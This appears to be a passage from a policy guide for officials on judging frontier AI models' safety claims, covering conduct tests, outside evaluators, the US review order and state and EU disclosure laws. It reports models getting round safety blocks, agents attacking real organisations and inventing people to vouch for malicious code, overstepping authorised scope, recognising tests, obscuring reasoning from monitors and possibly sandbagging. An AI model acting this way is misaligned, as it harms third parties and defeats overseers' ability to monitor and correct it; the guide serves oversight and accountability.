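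Managers choosing a tool for staff need results for the shipped product, but those defending a network should care more about the tests without safeguards, because attackers won't always use the shipped product. AISI reported in July that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds for harder tasks, a model with Astra's ability could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

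The same distinction applies to a model's own conduct. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and many chances to do the wrong thing. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which gives the model written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. Customers get the policy by default. The table gives the share of tests with a harmful outcome.

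| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the outcomes tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Sending data out improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Without the policy, Astra's overall rate is less than a fifth of Sol's. With the policy, which customers get with both models, Astra's rate is a little over a third of Sol's. A developer could truthfully advertise either ratio. The policy also helped Sol much more than Astra, so an agency can't assume that a safeguard will help the next model as much as it helped the last one. The tasks were designed to be unusually difficult, so the percentages don't predict rates in ordinary office work.

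### Testing what a model chooses to do

Conduct tests check whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. The UK AI Security Institute calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than testing capabilities, where the model has a reason to do its best. In a conduct test, testers usually give the model an ordinary task, add an obstacle or temptation, and record what it does.

In one such test, OpenAI began each task just after a second model had blocked an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, the models met a warning or an access error in the software. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished, so it can't have trained Astra on them.

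Developers can also replay real work. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI took records of its employees' past tasks and had each model write the next step. An automated monitor then flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, though it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys. This method is closer to daily use than a planted temptation, but it covers only the work of one company's engineers.

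One of AISI's best-known results of 2026 was an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in late July in which seven models tried to hack two simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had left the internet connected so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

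Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the number of runs is the better measure. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, although OpenAI (2026) points out that the instructions identified the target networks and named several systems as off limits. In some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible, but agents also overstepped in runs without that error. The software developer Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet and the missing filters. AISI accepts that its setup contributed, but it had not expected behaviour this severe. AISI took three days to notice the behaviour because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

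The second result came from a test that AISI designed with such incidents in mind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the findings, which AISI published on 28 September. AISI gave pre-release Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by chance and earlier attempts had failed. AISI simulated everything, including the internet, and the cyber filters were off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

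Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. OpenAI's system card has related figures from AISI that don't match the 29.2%, so an aide shouldn't combine the two. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI explicitly ruled the internet out, that fell to 2 of 500. An agency that uses agents can easily do the same by writing down what the agent must not touch. It shouldn't rely on the instruction alone, because two failures in 500 is still a lot for an office that runs thousands of tasks a week.

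### When the model recognises the test

Models increasingly recognise when their conduct is being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised the test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort. Apollo saw very little misconduct from Astra, but concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often showed signs of recognising the tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

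A model can also behave worse than usual if it believes that nothing around it is real. AISI says the main limit of its September test is that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their scope. So "it knew that it was only a test" is a weak defence of bad behaviour in a test. Developers can partly check how recognising a test affects behaviour by excluding every case where the model shows visible signs of it. When OpenAI did this with the replayed tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

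That check, like much of today's monitoring, depends on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that this reasoning has become substantially less informative. Astra writes down less that would reveal misconduct, has more control over what it writes, and can do harder tasks without writing out its reasoning. Most of the evidence that it can escape monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is deliberately underperforming on safety tasks. This is one researcher's suspicion, but outsiders now have less evidence for dismissing it.

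The change also makes some of the favourable results less certain. OpenAI identified misconduct in the replayed tasks by judging the model's reasoning, so part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misconduct. Officials should give more weight to tests that record actions, such as whether the model tried to get round a block, because they don't have this weakness.

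OpenAI answers that monitoring is only an additional layer, and that the main protection has to be a model that isn't inclined to misbehave. This is less reassuring because the evidence for good conduct relies partly on the same monitoring. The company seems to recognise this problem. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes a proposal from the turn of December 2026, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of ability. They would first have to prove that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough.

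### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has already withheld one major model from the public because of its conduct. According to KTVU, the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, saying it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level of cyber ability only weeks before, so a high level of danger evidently did not by itself stop a release if the company trusted the model and its safeguards.

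The decision shows that conduct tests can change what a developer does, at some commercial cost. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and outsiders haven't seen most of the evidence behind it. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November, about seven weeks later. A legislator could reasonably ask which tests GPT-6.1 failed, whether GPT-6.2 was given the same ones, and what the results were.

### Questions for the developer

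Officials need no technical knowledge to ask the questions below, and most of the answers are numbers, dates or names that they can check for completeness.

| Question | What a satisfactory answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards were on in each test you cite? | The version and settings for every result, and a repeat of the main tests on the product as customers get it |
| Who can use the abilities you have restricted? | The number of approved users, the grounds for refusal, and how quickly you can withdraw access |
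| How long did skilled outsiders need to get past all the safeguards together? | Who tried, for how many hours, what they achieved, and the result of a retest after repairs |
| How often do the safeguards block legitimate work? | A rate for the official's own field, and a way for users to get a wrong refusal corrected |
| What has the model done beyond its instructions? | Counts out of a stated total, from tests and from internal use, with the worst cases described |
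| How often did the model seem to recognise a test? | A rate for each conduct test, and the results without those cases |
| How much of your evidence depends on the model's written reasoning? | Separate results for tests that record actions, and a comparison with the previous model |
| How soon would you notice misconduct, and who can stop it? | Response times from real events, the hours that staff are on duty, and a named role with authority to shut the model down |
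| What result would have stopped this release? | A limit that the developer wrote down before testing, and how close the model came to it |

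## Finding out who checked the developer's claims

Much of what the public knows about Astra comes from OpenAI's own tests, or from outside tests that OpenAI summarised in its system card. Developers use the word "independent" for many kinds of outside check, including those by firms they pay and those by government laboratories.

### Degrees of independence

The table ranks four sources of assurance, starting with the least independent of the developer.

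| Who does the checking | Who pays | Who decides what the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer |
| An evaluator that the developer hires | The developer | Depends on the contract, which may require the developer's consent |
| A government institute | Taxpayers | The government |
| An evaluator with its own funding and the right to publish | Donors, or the evaluator itself | The evaluator, apart from agreed redactions |

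Even an evaluator in the bottom row needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. An independent check also isn't necessarily thorough, because the developer's staff know the model best and a fully independent group with two days on site can easily miss things. The order of the two middle rows depends on the country, because a government institute that has stopped publishing gives the public less information than a hired firm that may publish.

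Developers have used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent evaluations of early model versions to GPT-4, and describes outside teams applying their own methods. In its answers to a questionnaire about its o3 model, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes and three private laboratories as testers. It said that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", with OpenAI itself deciding what is relevant.

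### Questions that reveal independence

An official can usually judge an outside check by asking who paid for it, which version of the model the evaluator tested, how long the testing lasted, what access the evaluator had, who could edit the report, and what the report leaves out.

An evaluator's financial ties to a developer include any other business between them. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture may still do the job well, but an unfavourable report could put that joint business at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

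The version matters because testers often see a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests miss problems that arise earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but the argument is sound. The amount of time testers get also matters. Apollo had only three days to test Astra for deception.

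A tester's access can range from a chat window to nearly everything an employee sees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. A tester with only the public product could not have studied how those companies' own agents behave.

The last two questions, about editing and omissions, are the hardest to answer from outside. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, visited OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits, and that the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information. The researchers also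 changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it, but said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that they had feared deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future, and that this influenced their decisions about the text.

The researchers also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). These admissions make the report more useful, because a reader can see where it might be wrong. METR's Frontier Risk Report similarly states near the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If an outside report has no such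 statement, an aide can ask the evaluator, rather than the developer, whether it would sign one.

### Pre-release review in the United States

An aide searching for work by the Commerce Department's testing centre will need all three of its names. The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, responsible for arranging voluntary testing agreements with developers. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is a September 2026 order, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, that requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

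Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

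President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a review in three steps:

1. The government tests a model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
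2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes this as a review before public release, as did much of the press. But under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Taft also reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

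The review covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be reviewed for that risk. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using it to create any licensing or permit requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

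The government completed the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and nobody has to release the results or say which companies took part. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted Astra. An official can work out from this that the government had a chance to test Astra's hacking ability, but not whether it did so thoroughly, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

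The administration was reviewing models before the framework existed. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for two weeks OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited set of approved organisations. Export controls had already shut down Anthropic's most capable models for 19 days. There were no published criteria for either company to meet. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, thinks the developers complied because resisting would have been worse for them, so the reviews were voluntary mainly in a legal sense. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been unhappy with the inconsistency and hoped the framework would end it.

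### Who the testing centre answers to

CAISSI is still part of the Commerce Department, but its position has become less clear. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, AP reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP cited two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions.

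Critics told AP that the change could let politics influence the centre's findings, or let the government soften them to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell, because the centre no longer publishes its assessments. It also has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and dismissed him within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

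The British institute, AISI, also has no regulatory powers and depends on developers for access. But it publishes many of its results, including a report on a hacking exercise of its own that reached real organisations. Since AISI published this failure, it is probably not suppressing much to protect developers, though readers can't rule that out. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, partly because AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

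AISI is much larger than CAISSI. AP puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISSI this year, including half of a two-year loan, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that. Both estimates imply $80–90 million for AISI. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times the staff. A bill in the US House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but neither change would by itself make CAISSI publish.

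### Five questions for a secret review

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She wants to know whether officials are applying rules or just using their discretion, and she proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. Most of the answers in the table come from the text of the order.

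| De Mooy's question | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Its cyber abilities, as judged by the NSA's director. The threshold is secret. |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order has no rule on extensions or expiry. |
| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Roughly 100 organisations had access in August. The criteria are unpublished. |
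| What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong? | The order provides no appeal. |
| What will the public be told, and when? | The order requires no public report. |

De Mooy bases her proposal on export control. For decades the US government has published limits on encryption and computer hardware, so that companies know when the rules apply to them, but has kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes the same for AI, along with written reasons for each decision and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were. Publishing this information would not help an attacker much.

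She also wants release to be the default when the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would protect developers from open-ended delay, but models would sometimes be released before the testers had finished. A legislator who likes her other proposals could reasonably reject this one.

A Semafor columnist argues for tolerating the secrecy. He compares AI with aviation in the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so in his view the government isn't hiding a working safety test. He thinks the review is really meant to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities and defences against them, which any government would want to keep private.

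He is probably right about the purpose, since the order is mostly about securing computer systems. But his argument also means that the review gives the public no assurance of safety. De Mooy expects developers to be able to advertise that a model has completed the government's review. If the review is meant to give the security agencies a head start, a county that buys the model because of that statement has learned nothing about whether the model is safe. Secrecy about methods also doesn't explain why the government can't publish how many models it reviewed.

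Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) instead objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

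The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. They already work for some of the agencies whose judgement they would check, which would help them start quickly but is awkward for an outside check. The proposal would add time and cost to a 30-day review, though Liu considers this manageable because the contracts already exist. It would probably catch technical mistakes, but legislators and the public would need a separate publication rule to learn the results.

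### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman quickly made a matching promise for OpenAI. On 29 September leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes its wording, under which companies are to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord doesn't set out how the reviews should work, so a company can choose its own reviewer and terms. (Audits that a law requires are a separate matter.)

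More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. They asked for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, they also argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, which would be more control than the companies' public promises suggested. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting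 approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio. One of its criteria for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

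A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, and may withhold information on security and other grounds |
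| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | Models during training | Not stated | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish |

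These arrangements give outsiders more access than they had when Astra came out, but less than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

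The rule about staff matters more because of a dispute in October. OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but either way, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer a concern to an assessor.

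The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's willingness to run the pilot without being legally required to, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems fair based on the published terms. OpenAI presents the pilot as support for its commitments under the accord, which are less demanding.

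METR works inside both companies, on terms that seem broader at Anthropic than at OpenAI. An aide therefore can't judge a report's independence from METR's name alone and should look up the terms each time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a format that would suit non-specialists well. The developer states its safety claims, the evaluator tries to verify or disprove each one, and the public gets a report. An official could then read the result for each claim.

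### Grades for companies

Several organisations grade whole companies on safety. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A panel of outside experts then graded the companies on this evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D-. Some of the evidence comes from the companies' own answers to questionnaires, such as OpenAI's answers about o3.

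SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed only companies' frontier safety frameworks. Its study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The frameworks most often lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

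The two organisations don't always rank companies in the same order. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D, while SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both could be right, because SaferAI graded what companies had promised in writing, while the institute also considered what they did. A company that ignores its well-written framework would do better with SaferAI. An official quoting a grade should say what the grader measured.

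Both grades assess companies, not individual models. OpenAI's C+ dates from December 2025. The next year, the company released GPT-6 Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct, and the same grade applies to both. The grade also doesn't distinguish a model with its safeguards on from one without them. A company's grade can still help an agency choose a long-term supplier, because it indicates how the company may handle its next model and how much it will disclose. The agency needs evidence about the product even when the grade is high, and a low grade is a reason to ask for more.

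Public tests of individual models are closer to what an official needs, but some of the testers also work for developers. One is Gray Swan, which estimated how often hidden instructions could hijack Astra and also has a public tracker, dated December 2026. Such a firm has skills and attack methods that few others have, but it also has customers among the companies it compares in public, so the question about payment applies to the tracker as well as to its private work. An official using such results should ask which of the listed developers are customers, whether any of them can delay or veto a result, and whether any had already bought tests that use the same attacks. A developer that had bought them could have trained its model to resist those attacks, which would make the model look safer in the tracker than it is against new ones.

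## What the law obliges developers to disclose

Most outside checks on a model, including the federal review under Executive Order 14409, happen only if the developer agrees to them, but some disclosures are required by law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the EU regulates them through its AI Act. Officials can use these laws as a list of what the developer has to publish or file, and a missing item may be a breach.

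### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act covers two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

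Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also publish a frontier safety framework, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation in court, but only from large developers.

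The law is about "catastrophic risk". The New York and Illinois texts, which closely follow California's, require both a certain scale of harm and a certain cause. The risk must be that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Press summaries of the term can mislead. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, and more than $1 billion of theft or damage as if any one were enough.

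A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Such an incident is one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
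- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has come to harm.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so summaries from 2025 are unreliable. The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two thresholds as California.

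The law differs from California's mainly in its reporting deadline and its administration. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also add reporting and publication requirements. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers can be fined.

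A large developer also has to file a disclosure statement giving its owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. If it doesn't, the office can fine it $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so an aide will no longer have to guess which companies consider themselves covered. Incident reports will stay confidential, but from 2028 the office will publish anonymised totals once a year.

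### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois' governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later. Its thresholds and fines match those in New York's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

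Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in its engrossed form, the version that one chamber sent to the other. An aide should check them against the signed Act before quoting them.

From 2028 the developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier models and give it the unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A consultancy that runs a joint business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, would at least have to argue that the joint business is not a financial interest of this kind. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

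The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. The bill does not require the auditor to test a model. California also passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they regulate who may do audits and do not require developers to be audited.

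### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

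The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined and must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

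Officials outside the EU institutions will see little of this material. The Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training content, but most of the safety documentation goes to the regulator. Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
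| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Published at release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Summary of training content |
| Filed with government | Quarterly summary of internal risks | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Notification; model report under the Code |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
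| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

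For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million. Fines under the American state laws are too small to deter a company of that size, so those laws depend more on publicity and the risk of a lawsuit.

### Why the thresholds count operations

Legislators used a computing threshold because a company can apply it to itself before it knows what its model can do. Developers plan and pay for computing in advance, so they can estimate the number of operations before training starts. More computing has also generally produced more capable models. Training on this scale is so expensive that universities and small firms fall below the threshold. The American figure dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The EU chose its own at the end of that year, when very few models were thought to exceed it.

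A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3, the model beneath R1:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the computation that the EU sets as its threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The later training that turned V3 into R1 added little computation. Yet on many reasoning tests R1 scored about as well as the best model OpenAI was then selling, so a model can come close to the frontier without triggering any of these laws. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but the New York and Illinois texts contain no similar power.

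California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the statute's findings, which are reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). It accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The threshold also excludes the computing a model uses to work out answers after training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled when testers let it reason for longer, with the same harness and no change in its training.

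The revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale could train the world's most powerful model and still count as an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework or any risk results, and the fines would not apply to it.

### Comparing a report with the statute

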